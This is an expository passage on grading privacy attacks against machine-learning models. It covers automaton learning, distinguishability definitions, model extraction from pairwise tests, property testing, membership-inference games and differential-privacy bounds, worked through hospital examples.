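L* also works on some simple prediction models. Suppose the hospital asks a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, gives whole-number points for each "yes" and flags a patient whose total exceeds a threshold. An automaton can read the answers one at a time, using its states to record the position in the list and the points so far. It needs a number of states roughly proportional to the number of questions multiplied by the sum of all the points and the threshold. L* can therefore learn such a model exactly, though extracting a neural network takes other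 methods.

L* is hard to use for an attack because it needs a teacher to correct the learner's proposals, and no hospital would do that for an attacker. Those corrections can reveal a lot. With the password device, if the learner first proposes a lamp that never comes on, the only possible counterexample is the password itself. But Angluin proved that no algorithm can identify every automaton from equivalence queries alone if the number of queries and the size of the proposed machines can grow no faster than some polynomial. For any proposal within that size limit, an unhelpful teacher can choose a counterexample that rules out only a tiny fraction of the remaining candidates. Extra computing power wouldn't help, because the answers don't contain enough information.

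A learner without a teacher can test a proposed machine on random inputs. If the machine were wrong on at least 1% of inputs, 300 random tests would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. But 300 random sequences of 20 presses would have only about a 0.03% chance of finding the password. Random testing can establish that a copy is usually right, but it provides little evidence about rare inputs. Even so, L* has many applications, including the design and verification of systems, according to Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*.

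In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied four kinds of query in addition to membership and equivalence queries. In a subset query, for example, the learner asks whether the target accepts everything the proposal accepts. For a grader, each kind of query allowed gives the attacker a different view.

### When the computers use random numbers

If a program uses random numbers, the same view no longer guarantees the same action, which can help the two servers. Aspnes describes an algorithm with r rounds for the case where message losses don't depend on the random numbers. Server A picks a random key from 1 to r and includes it in its messages. Each server also keeps a level, which starts at 0 and rises to one more than the highest level it has received from the other. At the end, a server switches if it knows the key, knows that both inputs are 1, and has a level at least as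 high as the key.

When every message arrives, both servers reach level r, so they both switch if their inputs are 1. When messages get lost, the two levels differ by at most one. The servers can disagree only if the key equals the higher level, which has a probability of at most 1/r, or 10% with ten rounds.

George Varghese and Nancy Lynch proved that this is nearly the best possible. They assumed that a server must stay if either input is 0. Let ε be the largest probability of disagreement that an algorithm allows. A server at level 0 has received no messages, so the other server might have input 0 and be certain to stay. The first server can then switch with probability at most ε. A server at level 1 can't rule out that the other is at level 0, so its limit is 2ε. Each further level adds another ε, so the limit at level r is (r + 1)ε. But when both inputs are 1 and every message arrives,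 both servers reach level r and must switch. So (r + 1)ε must be at least 1, and with ten rounds the risk can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%. Like the hybrid argument in cryptography, this proof limits the total change along a chain by limiting the change at each step.

Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, give a general definition of indistinguishability for randomised programs. A single execution can't show how likely an action was, so they compare whole trees of executions. They fix everything that isn't random, such as the inputs, the order in which messages arrive and the behaviour of any faulty computers, so that the tree branches only at random choices with known probabilities. They then reduce the tree to what one computer sees, listing each state the computer can reach with its probability.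 Two situations are indistinguishable to that computer if the reduced trees are identical, so it takes every action with the same probability in both.

They use this to prove a limit on how well a group can protect itself from a dishonest member. Suppose four hospitals each propose a different version of a model and must choose one. One hospital may be dishonest, and messages can take any length of time. The others can't wait for all four proposals, since a dishonest hospital might never send one, so they may have to decide after hearing only three. If they are certain to choose one of the three, at least one proposal has a probability of 1/3 or more of being chosen. That proposal might come from a dishonest hospital that otherwise follows the rules. The honest hospitals would see the same thing and choose it with the same probability. So no algorithm can guarantee more than a 2/3 probability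 of choosing an honest hospital's proposal. Goren and colleagues prove a general limit of 1 − f/(n − t) for n computers, of which up to t may be dishonest and f actually are. The limit applies unless enough of the inputs agree, and they give an algorithm that achieves it.

### How this compares with the cryptographic test

The tests can disagree about the same case, as they do for the hospital model that reports its confidence as high, medium or low. All three answers are possible whether or not the patient's record was in the training set, so for every run with the record, there is a run without it that gives the attacker the same view. Under the definition of Goren and colleagues, the two worlds are distinguishable because the probabilities of the answers differ, and a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Only the cryptographic test measures the difference, as an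 advantage of 0.3.

Exact indistinguishability is still useful for grading because it identifies pairs of models that no attacker can separate, even with unlimited computing power. But a pair that is distinguishable in this sense may be very hard to separate. Encryptions of 0 and 1 in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme never produce the same view, yet cryptographers don't expect an eavesdropper with limited computing power to tell them apart. Goren and colleagues think it may be possible to restate proofs about distributed systems in cryptographic terms, but they expect this to need substantial technical changes and aren't sure it would bring new insight.

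The tests also differ in how many observers they consider. The basic cryptographic game has one distinguisher, which receives everything, while distributed computing gives each computer its own view. If every computer has exactly the same view in two executions, the computers learn nothing by pooling their views. When the test compares probabilities instead, pooling can reveal a difference that no single view shows. For example, a distinguisher needs three answers to detect the function built from two secret numbers. If an attacker submits 1 and 2 from one account and 3 from another, each account alone has an advantage of 0, but together they have an advantage of about 0.99. A limit of two queries per account would protect this function only if nobody could open a second account.

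## Choosing a strong or a weak version of the test

Inria's plan does not define "strong" and "weak". A test of an attack involves at least seven separate choices, and researchers already use the two words to describe most of them.

| Choice | Versions | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the case | Chance, the grader, or the attacker | A random case measures the typical risk, a fixed case the risk to one particular patient, and the attacker's choice the highest risk. |
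| What the attacker knows beforehand | A little, or nearly everything | Little knowledge is often realistic. Assuming a lot covers attackers who turn out to be well informed. |
| Who picks the queries | Chance or the attacker | Random queries suit someone who only sees ordinary traffic. Anyone with an account can usually choose. |
| What the model reveals | Labels, scores, or parameters | The version should match what the service returns. Parameters also cover a leak or a theft. |
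| Computing power | Limited or unlimited | Real attackers have limits. A guarantee without limits survives faster computers and better methods. |
| How often the guess must be right | More often than chance, or almost always | A slight advantage can already reveal a leak. Acting on a single case takes near certainty. |
| Which pairs the attack must separate | Some pair, or every pair | One pair is enough to prove that something leaks. Copying a model takes all the pairs that matter. |

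In the first five rows, the later versions mostly help the attacker, so an attack that needs them ranks lower. In the last two rows, the later version requires more of the attacker. An attack can therefore be strong in one row and weak in another.

"Strong membership inference" has at least three meanings. One meaning concerns computing effort. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, call an attack strong if it trains many reference models, which serve the same purpose as shadow models. They trained more than 4,000, but against language models trained in the usual way, their attack ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another meaning concerns side knowledge. Salem and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows a lot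 beforehand, including the two possible training sets, and only has to say which one produced the model.

*On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) defines strong membership inference as the harder task of telling a member from a non-member that closely resembles it. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's age but not their blood pressure. The attacker could try every possible pressure and keep the version that a membership attack classifies as a member, but this works only if the attack can separate the true record from near-copies. Zhao and colleagues tested five membership attacks, which could pick out members among ordinary non-members but did badly on close ones. They also proved that an attacker who can't do the harder task can't recover missing values exactly.

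### Reasons for choosing one version over another

A grader who doesn't know how well informed an attacker will be can assume the best-informed one. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) considers an attacker who knows every training record but one and has two candidates for the last. Any protection that defeats this attacker also defeats ordinary membership attacks and accurate reconstruction of the missing record. But a privacy setting too loose to stop this attacker may still prevent accurate reconstruction. A hospital that worries only about reconstruction but tests against this attacker could therefore add more noise in training than it needs, making its model somewhat less accurate.

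Random queries suit an attacker who has obtained a log of past patients and their scores. Logs have a further limitation when the aim is to compare models. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, studies whether a model does anything that a mixture of other models couldn't do. He proves that logs can't settle this, however long they are, if the models answered different queries. One hospital's model may flag more patients simply because its patients are older. An auditor who sends the same chosen inputs to every model avoids the problem. In a simplified setting where the answers depend linearly on d known features, the number of queries this takes is proportional to

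(dσ² / γ²) × log(Nd / δ)

where σ² is the noise in the answers, γ is the size of the difference to detect, N is the number of models and δ is the permitted chance of error. Halving γ quadruples the number of queries. Going from a thousand models to a million raises it by only about 60%, if there are three features and δ is 5%.

Limits on computing power can change the result. Kireeva and Bandeira (2025), in *Average-case complexity in statistical inference*, give the example of a hidden clique. Suppose any two of a million people have an even chance of knowing each other, except in a hidden group where everyone knows everyone else. An exhaustive search can detect the group once it has more than about 40 members, but Kireeva and Bandeira know of no efficient method for groups much smaller than 1,000. An attacker with unlimited computing power could therefore detect a group of 100, but a realistic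 attacker probably couldn't.

Statisticians use "strong" and "weak" mainly to describe how often a test guesses right. For Kireeva and Bandeira, a test strongly distinguishes two worlds if both of its error rates approach zero as the problem grows. In *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), weak detection means any non-trivial advantage over guessing. The weak goal can be strictly easier. *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing* (2026) proves this for tests that use low-degree polynomials to tell how many blocks of raised values are hidden in a table of random numbers. These tests can succeed weakly with a fainter signal than they need to succeed strongly.

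The difference disappears if the attacker can keep collecting independent samples. Ermakov (2014), in *On Consistent Hypothesis Testing*, calls two sets of possibilities weakly distinguishable if one test has an advantage above some fixed δ for every pair with one possibility from each set. He proves that enough independent samples then make both error rates as small as desired. With an advantage of 0.3 per sample, 100 samples are enough to cut each error rate to about 1%. This doesn't help with the hidden blocks, because there is only one table to look at. Ermakov's version is weak in how often the guess must be right but strong in the last row of the table, because it covers every pair.

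In *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025), a weak test only has to rule out one of M candidates. With eight candidate models, a blind guess would correctly rule out a wrong one seven times out of eight.

### Definitions for a class of models

Nobody seems to have published definitions of strong and weak distinguishability for a class of models. The two definitions below combine published ideas: the advantage from cryptography, the requirement on every pair from statistics, and distance from property testing. Inria may settle on different definitions.

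Suppose an attacker faces one model from a known class and has a fixed rule for choosing queries. The rule may take earlier answers into account, but it has to be the same whichever model is the target, because the attacker doesn't know the target in advance. The way the attacker reads the resulting view may depend on which pair is in question. The distance between two models is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which they give different answers. (It is 1 minus the fidelity, a common measure of how good a copy is.)

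- An attack *weakly distinguishes* the class at level a if it tells at least one pair of models apart with an advantage of at least a.
- An attack *strongly distinguishes* the class at distance g and level a if it does so for every pair of models at least g apart.

The other rows of the table still have to be specified, so a complete grade must also state, for example, that the attacker had ten chosen queries, saw only labels and had unlimited computing power. If the class contains any pair at least g apart, strong distinguishability implies weak distinguishability at the same level. A smaller g makes the strong version harder to achieve. With black-box access, g must be above zero because no query can distinguish two models that always give the same answer.

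### A class of threshold models

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and model t answers 1 for inputs of t or more and 0 for the rest. There are 1,001 models, one for each threshold t from 1 to 1,001, and model 1,001 always answers 0. The distance between two models is the difference between their thresholds divided by 1,000.

Models 400 and 401 differ only on input 400. A random query has one chance in 1,000 of hitting that input, so it takes 2,995 random queries to have a 95% chance of separating them. One chosen query does it with certainty. For two models at distance d, the advantage from n random queries is

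1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

because the views are identical until a query lands on an input where the models differ, and one such query settles the matter.

An attacker who can choose inputs needs only one query to learn whether t is at most 500, because model t answers 1 at input 500 exactly when t ≤ 500. Each further query can halve the remaining range. At most 501 candidates are left after the first answer, then 251, then 126, and only one after ten queries. Nine queries wouldn't be enough, because nine yes-or-no answers can form only 512 different patterns. The attacker has to see each answer before choosing the next query. An attacker who had to submit all the queries at once would need all 1,000 inputs to be sure of identifying t, because neighbouring models differ on only one input, and that input is different for each pair.

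| Attack | Advantage on models 1 and 1,001 | Advantage on models 400 and 401 | Smallest distance at which it is strong at level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random query | 1 | 0.001 | 0.950 |
| One query at 500 | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| 100 random queries | 1 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| 2,995 random queries | 1 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Ten queries, each chosen after the last answer | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

All five attacks weakly distinguish the class at level 1, the highest possible, because models 1 and 1,001 disagree on every input. The weak grade is therefore little help in comparing these attacks. It is more useful when any leak would be a surprise. The strong grade separates all the attacks except the last two, which get the same strong grade but differ in the number of queries and in who chooses them.

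### From telling models apart to copying one

If an attack strongly distinguishes a finite class at a high enough level, the attacker can also extract the target up to distance g. Suppose the class has N models, including the target, and the attack is strong at distance g and level a. The attacker collects one view and then reasons as follows.

1. For every pair of models at least g apart, the attacker applies that pair's test to the view. The test names one of the two as the winner.
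2. The advantage of a test is 1 minus the sum of its two error rates, so each error rate is at most 1 − a. The target therefore loses any one of its comparisons with a probability of at most 1 − a.
3. The target takes part in at most N − 1 comparisons. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if they depend on one another. So the target wins all its comparisons with a probability of at least 1 − (N − 1)(1 − a).
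4. The attacker picks any model that has lost no comparison. If the target has won all of its own, every model at distance g or more has lost to the target. The attacker's pick must then be closer than g.

For the threshold models, 194 random queries give an advantage of more than 0.99995 on every pair at least 0.05 apart. By a union bound over the 1,001 models, the attacker's copy is then wrong on fewer than 50 of the 1,000 inputs with a probability of at least 95%. Only 72 random queries are needed for the same result. The union bound gives a higher number because it adds up the chances of failing to rule out each distant model, although a single query just above the threshold can rule out hundreds of them at once.

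If a is too low, the formula in step 3 guarantees nothing. At a = 0.3 and N = 1,001 the bound is far below zero. The attacker can make up for this with independent views, for instance from fresh random queries, by applying each pair's test to every view and looking at how often it names each model. The number of views needed for a 95% chance of success is then at most about

(2 / a²) × ln(20N)

which comes to 221 for 1,001 models and 374 for a million. The attacker can use the same views for all the comparisons, because the union bound doesn't require the tests to be independent. Statisticians do the same when they choose among candidate distributions. *Locally Private Hypothesis Selection* (2020) notes that in the ordinary case, without special privacy rules, one set of samples serves every comparison, and that its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

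The number of comparisons grows much faster. The threshold models form 500,500 pairs, which a computer can compare easily. If the hospital's model has three parameters, each with 1,000 possible values, there are a billion candidates and about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. At a billion comparisons a second, checking them all would take about 16 years. A network with a million eight-bit weights has too many possible settings for any computer to list, though the natural logarithm of that number is only about 5.5 million.

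If the model always gives the same answer to the same query, the attacker can save comparisons by discarding every candidate that contradicts an answer, which takes one pass through the list. For noisy views, *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) describes a statistical method called the Scheffé tournament, which compares all pairs and picks the candidate with the most wins. A knockout version eliminates losers, so the number of comparisons is roughly proportional to the number of candidates. *Data Structures for Density Estimation* (2023) makes the knockout version even faster by using fewer samples in the early rounds.

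These methods also work, though less exactly, when the truth isn't on the list, as is usual when copying a real model. According to *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* (2025), the winner of the Scheffé tournament can be nine times as far from the truth as the best candidate. A method from 2024 achieves the best possible factor, three, in nearly linear time, but even linear time is far too long for the million-weight network.

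A similar argument turns membership inference into the recovery of whole records. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) applies a membership test to every record on a list of candidates and keeps those the test flags as members. For a training set of n records, the list has n²/δ entries, and the test may flag a given non-member with a probability of about δ²/n². With 100 training records and δ = 0.01, the list has a million candidates and the false-positive rate is about one in a hundred million. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm on the whole list is at most about 1%.

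Levi and Dagan give the attacker a large advantage by letting it design the distribution that the training records come from. Most of the attacker's work is again going through the list of candidates. To avoid listing every possible record, Levi and Dagan construct data that fall into a manageable number of categories, so the attacker has to test only one candidate per category.

### Property testing

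Many questions about a model can be answered without copying it. A regulator may only want to know whether the model has some property, such as flagging every patient with a score of 500 or more. In property testing, the tester must, with probability at least 2/3, accept any model that has the property and reject any model at distance g or more from every model that has it. The tester may give either answer for a model that lacks the property but is less than g away from one that has it.

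Property testing lies between strong and weak distinguishability. An attacker whose extraction argument succeeds at least 2/3 of the time can test any property by accepting if some model that has lost no comparison has the property. If the target has the property, the target itself is such a model. If the target is far from the property, every model that has the property has lost to the target. A property tester can in turn weakly distinguish any class that contains both models with the property and models far from it, because it accepts the first kind at least 2/3 of the time and the second at most 1/3 of the time, an advantage of at least 1/3.

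A tester can need many fewer queries if it only has to distinguish models that have a property from models that are far from having it. Threshold models with t ≤ 500 output 1 at every input from 500 upward, so a tester with random queries can reject as soon as it gets a 0 in that range. If it only has to reject models at distance 0.05 or more, which are those with t ≥ 550, 22 random queries give it the required 2/3 chance. If it also had to reject model 501, it would need 1,099 random queries. A tester that can choose its query needs only one in either case.

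*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) applies property testing to neural networks, using a tester that reads individual weights instead of submitting inputs. In the basic case, the network has one hidden layer, takes n bits as input, and outputs 0 or 1. One property studied is that the network always outputs 0. A network is far from this property if changing a fraction ε of its weights can't produce one that outputs 0 on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

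Deciding exactly whether such a network always answers 0 is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in all cases. The number of weights the tester reads doesn't depend on the size of the network, though the bound on that number grows as 1/ε⁶, which is a million at ε = 0.1. Some networks that this tester can recognise as far from the property give 0 on almost every input, so a tester that tries random inputs would need a number of tries that grows exponentially with n.

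The result also applies to checking whether two models are equivalent, because a tester can combine two networks into a larger one that outputs 0 on every input exactly when the two networks always agree. The tester would need to read both models' weights to do this.

Czumaj and Sohler's distance treats all inputs as equally likely. They also considered inputs that come from an unknown distribution, as a hospital's patients do, when the tester can only draw samples from it. They proved that in the worst case the number of queries must then grow nearly in proportion to n, even for the property of always answering 0.

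## Grading a membership attack: which training set was used?

In membership inference, the two worlds are two training sets that differ in one record. Researchers have written several games for this, often differing in a single line, and the same attack on the same release can get very different grades depending on the game. We can see this in an example simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a hospital has one bit for each of 100 patients, 1 if the patient came back within a month and 0 if not, and publishes the number of ones. To the attacker, each patient's bit is as random as a fair coin flip. The target is a patient whose bit is 1, and the attacker wants to know whether the target is one of the 100. If not, another patient, with their own bit, takes the target's place. Counting is much simpler than training a model, but both turn a set of records into published numbers, so the same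 games apply.

### The standard game

Most published grades follow a game from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, which dates from 2018. One round goes as follows:

1. The challenger draws n records independently from a population D. These form the training set S, and the challenger trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. On tails, the challenger draws z afresh from D.
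4. The attacker receives z, the model, n and D, and guesses how the coin landed.

The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, the same p₁ − p₀ as in the cryptographic game.

In line 3, a fresh record might already be in S. Some later papers rule this out, but then an attacker can score without using the model. Salem and colleagues' *SoK* has an example in which half the population shares one record and everyone else's record is rare. The training set almost certainly contains the common record, so non-members drawn from outside S almost never have it. An attacker who ignores the model and calls every common record a member gets an advantage of nearly 0.5. In Yeom and colleagues' version, which allows the overlap, the same attacker gets 0, because half the fresh draws have the common record too. However, even a perfect attacker falls slightly short of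 1 in that version, because calling a fresh draw a member counts as a mistake even when the record is in S.

In the standard membership game, the grade is the same whether the coin is flipped before or after training. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, object to games that flip it before, arguing that a real owner trains once and that membership is then a fact about the record rather than the model. Salem and colleagues rewrite the standard game in that order. The challenger draws n − 1 records, a target and a replacement, then trains on the n − 1 records plus either the target or the replacement, depending on the coin. The coin, model and target have the same joint distribution as in the original game.

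To apply this form to the hospital's count, suppose the target's bit is 1. If the target is in, the count is 1 plus the number of ones among the other 99 patients. If the target is out, the replacement's bit is 1 only half the time. A count of c is c/50 times as likely with the target in as with the target out, so the best rule is to guess "in" when the count is above 50. The attacker then guesses "in" 50% of the time when the target is in and 46% of the time when the target is out, an advantage of 0.04. The advantage is the same for a target whose bit is 0, so the grade is also 0.04 when the target is random, as in the standard game.

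### What stays fixed from round to round

That grade is an average over training sets, training runs and target records. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) defines four games by holding some of these fixed.

| Game | Training set | Randomness in training | Target record | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | new each round | new each round | new each round | comparing attacks in general |
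| Fixed model | fixed | fixed | new each round | auditing a released model |
| Fixed record | new each round | new each round | fixed | measuring the risk to one patient |
| Fixed record and dataset | fixed | new each round | fixed | testing a privacy guarantee |

Suppose the hospital has published a count of 60. In the fixed-model game, 60% of members have a 1, compared with 50% of fresh draws, so calling every 1 a member gives an advantage of 0.10. If the published count is 50, no attacker can beat chance. Weighted by how likely each count is, these advantages average exactly the 0.04 of the standard game. A hospital that knows only the average doesn't know which case it is in. (As in the cryptographic game, the attacker's method must not have the right guesses built in.)

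When the record is fixed, Ye and colleagues leave the absent target out without replacing it, so the two training sets differ in size. Salem and colleagues think this usually matters little, because training sets are large. For the count, leaving the target out instead of replacing it doubles the advantage from 0.04 to 0.08, because a replacement has the same bit as the target half the time, which makes the two training sets identical. Replacements rarely match the target when records are detailed.

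Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, measured how misleading an average over training sets can be. They took 1,000 records from a US census dataset and trained Synthpop, a program that generates artificial records resembling real ones. For each real record, they graded a membership attack in two ways. One used many different training sets, half of them containing the record. The other used a single training set with the record swapped in or out, and otherwise varied only the random seed.

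They measured risk by the AUC, here the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a model trained with the record than to one trained without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and they counted a record as high-risk above 0.8. The average over training sets missed 94% of the records that were high-risk in the actual training set. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures, it missed 40%. This is probably because the most exposed records are outliers, and a record that stands out in one dataset may be ordinary in another.

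### Close non-members and larger targets

Zhao and colleagues' "strong" membership game changes line 3. On tails, the challenger picks a member at random and draws a record within a distance r of it, where r might be the number of yes-or-no answers that may differ. They prove that an attack can have a real advantage in the standard game and none in this one. Their construction uses a model that gives the same answer for a training record and the records near it.

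Real models behaved similarly. One dataset had 467 yes-or-no features about the places people visited, and its non-members were made by flipping features of members. An attack based on the model's error had an AUC of about 0.7 when ten features differed and stayed close to 0.5 when one to three did. Retraining the attacks with close non-members among the examples didn't help. A hospital should use this game if it worries that an attacker who knows most of a patient's file could confirm the rest. If it worries that someone could learn that the patient was in the training set at all, the standard game fits better, because the attacker can learn that without telling the patient's file from a near-copy.

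The target can also be larger than one record. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) considers several people or organisations who train part of a model together, and an attacker who tries to find out whether a particular one took part. A strong attacker has the samples used in training, while a weak one has only other samples from the same source. Both succeeded using only queries, without training shadow models, but the strong attacker had a sizeable advantage. By analogy, an attacker who wants to know whether a hospital contributed data might need only a few files from patients whose records were not used in training.

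### Differential privacy as a limit on the best-informed attacker

The other way to change the game is to tell the attacker more. In a version by Chang and Shokri, which Salem and colleagues describe, the attacker picks the target but the rest of the training set is random. For the count this changes nothing, since all patients are equally exposed. In the game that Salem and colleagues call strong membership inference, the attacker knows both possible training sets but doesn't pick them. In the most demanding game for the defender, the attacker picks everything:

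1. The attacker picks two training sets of the same size that differ in one record.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and trains on one of them.
3. The attacker sees the model and guesses which one it was.

When the output is the exact count, the attacker picks two datasets that differ only in the target's bit. Their counts differ by one, so the output shows which dataset was used, and the advantage is 1. The advantage is also 1 for any deterministic training method, unless its output is the same for every such pair.

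Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a limit on this game. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record and every rule for guessing,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The usual definition of differential privacy applies the same bound to sets of outputs. The probability of any set under one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. This bound limits membership attacks because a guessing rule is a set of outputs for which the attacker guesses "in". With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. The δ allows a small chance that the guarantee fails, and practitioners usually set it below 1/n, where n is the number of records in the dataset.

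Humphries and colleagues derive the limit on the advantage in a few lines. Write T and F for the two rates. Since the definition treats the two datasets alike, it also applies to guesses of "out", which have a probability of 1 − F in one world and 1 − T in the other:

T ≤ e^ε F + δ

1 − F ≤ e^ε (1 − T) + δ

Adding these, and writing A for the advantage T − F, gives

1 + A ≤ e^ε (1 − A) + 2δ

and therefore

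A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

The limit also holds in the standard game, where the records are independent. It improves on an early bound of e^ε − 1 by Yeom and colleagues and a later bound by Erlingsson and colleagues, which is 1 − e^(−ε) when δ = 0.

| ε (with δ = 0) | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^(−ε) | (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.63 | 0.46 |
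| 2 | no limit | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.99 | 0.99 |

No smaller limit would hold for every algorithm. The hospital could publish one patient's bit, reporting it truthfully with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and flipping it otherwise. The two rates would then be 73% and 27%. Their ratio is e, so ε is 1, and their difference is 0.46.

The guarantee is weaker for someone with several records in the training set. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues note in *Computational Differential Privacy* that ε grows in proportion to the number of records that change together, so an ε of 0.1 for one record becomes 1 for someone with ten.

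### One count, six attackers

The hospital can make its count differentially private by adding Laplace noise of scale 1, a random number whose probability density falls by a factor of e for each unit away from zero in either direction. Changing one bit shifts the count by one, which changes the density of any published value by a factor of at most e, so the noisy count has ε = 1 and δ = 0. If the attacker picked the two datasets, the best rule is to guess the one whose count is closer to the published value. This gives a true-positive rate of about 70%, a false-positive rate of about 30%, and an advantage of 1 − e^(−1/2), or 0.39.

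| What the attacker knows | Advantage, exact count | Advantage, noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the bits are fair | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 49 of the other 99 bits | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 89 of the other 99 bits | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 98 of the other 99 bits | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| All 99 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All 99, and that the replacement's bit is 0 | 1 | 0.39 |

The last row shows the game in which the attacker picks the two datasets. In the other rows, a fresh draw replaces the target, so half the time there is nothing to detect.

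Most of the attacker's gain comes from learning the last few bits. An attacker who knows 89 of the other 99 bits is still right only 56% of the time. The noise makes almost no difference to an attacker who knows only the distribution, because the 99 unknown bits already vary the count by about 5 either way, while the noise typically shifts it by between 1 and 2.

The attacker's uncertainty can protect people without any added noise. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) makes this case for referendums, using an attacker who is unsure of only 100,000 votes, 1% of the total. If those votes look like coin flips to the attacker, learning the exact total gives an advantage of only about 0.0025 in telling whether a given person voted yes or no.

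### Limits on computing power

All these attackers have unlimited computing power. This assumption can be too strong even when the hospital adds noise, because software normally takes its noise from a pseudorandom generator, and an attacker with unlimited power could try every possible seed. Mironov and colleagues therefore proposed two computational versions of differential privacy in 2009.

One computational version of differential privacy keeps the inequality between the two rates but requires it only for efficient attackers, with a negligible term in place of δ. Removing that term would bring back ordinary differential privacy, because recognising one particular output takes very little computing power. The inequality would therefore hold for each output separately, and adding up these inequalities would prove it for every set of outputs. The other version requires that some truly differentially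 private algorithm exists whose output no efficient attacker can tell from the real algorithm's output.

An algorithm that meets the simulation version also meets the version based on efficient attackers. Mironov and colleagues left the converse open, but proved that the two versions become equivalent if the simulation may use a different private algorithm for each pair of datasets. *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy* also lists the converse as unknown.

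Relaxing the guarantee can improve accuracy when several parties hold the data. Suppose two hospitals want to know in how many places their lists of bits differ, without showing each other the lists. With computational privacy, Mironov and colleagues kept the error independent of the lists' length, and later work proved that ordinary differential privacy can't match this accuracy. A single hospital holding all its own data has less to gain. *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that, under the simulation version, it could run the truly private algorithm instead. *Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* (2025) describes the computational and ordinary notions as closely aligned for a single data holder, but describes a fundamental gap when each individual keeps their own data, because cryptography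 then lets those individuals imitate a trusted central party.

### Average patients, outliers and auditors

The average game suits a hospital that wants to compare two training methods or describe the typical risk, but it is a poor measure of the risk to unusual patients. Suppose the hospital publishes the total number of nights that 100 patients spent in its wards. Almost every patient stays zero nights or one, with equal probability, but one in 10,000 stays 60. When the target is one of these rare patients, their presence raises the total from around 50 to around 110. Even an attacker who knows only the distribution of stays then has an advantage of about 0.99. The advantage is below 1 mainly because the data may include another long stay. The average over random targets remains about 0.04 because such patients are rare.

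Research on trained models has found the same problem. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) compared attacks on random images with attacks on images chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones, such as images with wrong labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was between 2 and more than 50 times as high on the vulnerable images as on the random ones. One defence seemed among the most private when tested on the whole dataset but was the second worst for the vulnerable images. Measuring the risk to an outlier therefore requires a game with a fixed record, and preferably a fixed dataset. According to *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025), the practical test closest to differential privacy examines every record separately, which takes a lot of computing.

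An auditor who checks a claim such as ε = 1 should use the game in which the attacker picks both datasets. The claim covers every pair, so one pair that breaks the inequality is enough to refute it, and a low advantage on ordinary patients doesn't confirm it. Auditors also need to look at more than the advantage. On the noisy count, the rule with the highest advantage has rates of 69.7% and 30.3%, which prove only that ε is at least ln(0.697/0.303), or about 0.83. A more cautious rule says "in" only when the noisy count is at least as high as the true count with the target. Its rates are 50% and 18.4%, and their ratio is e, which shows that ε can't be below 1. If a fresh draw replaced the target instead, no rule could show that ε was above 0.62, and the auditor would underestimate the leak. (These are exact rates, whereas an auditor of a real model has to estimate them.)

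### Whether worst-case games overstate the risk

Few attackers know 99 of a hospital's 100 records, let alone pick them. Humphries and colleagues say such an attacker is often unrealistic, and *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) argues that differential privacy often overestimates what attackers know and so distorts published results more than necessary. For example, to publish the total of nights with ε = 1, the hospital would need to add Laplace noise of scale 60, because one patient can change the total by 60, and that noise would often exceed the total. The hospital could instead count at most five nights per patient and add noise of scale 5, but then it would understate long stays.

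Some worst-case assumptions exist mainly to make proofs possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who sees the model's parameters throughout training, which owners don't usually release. Such assumptions are a good reason to prefer a more realistic game when estimating the risk from a particular release.

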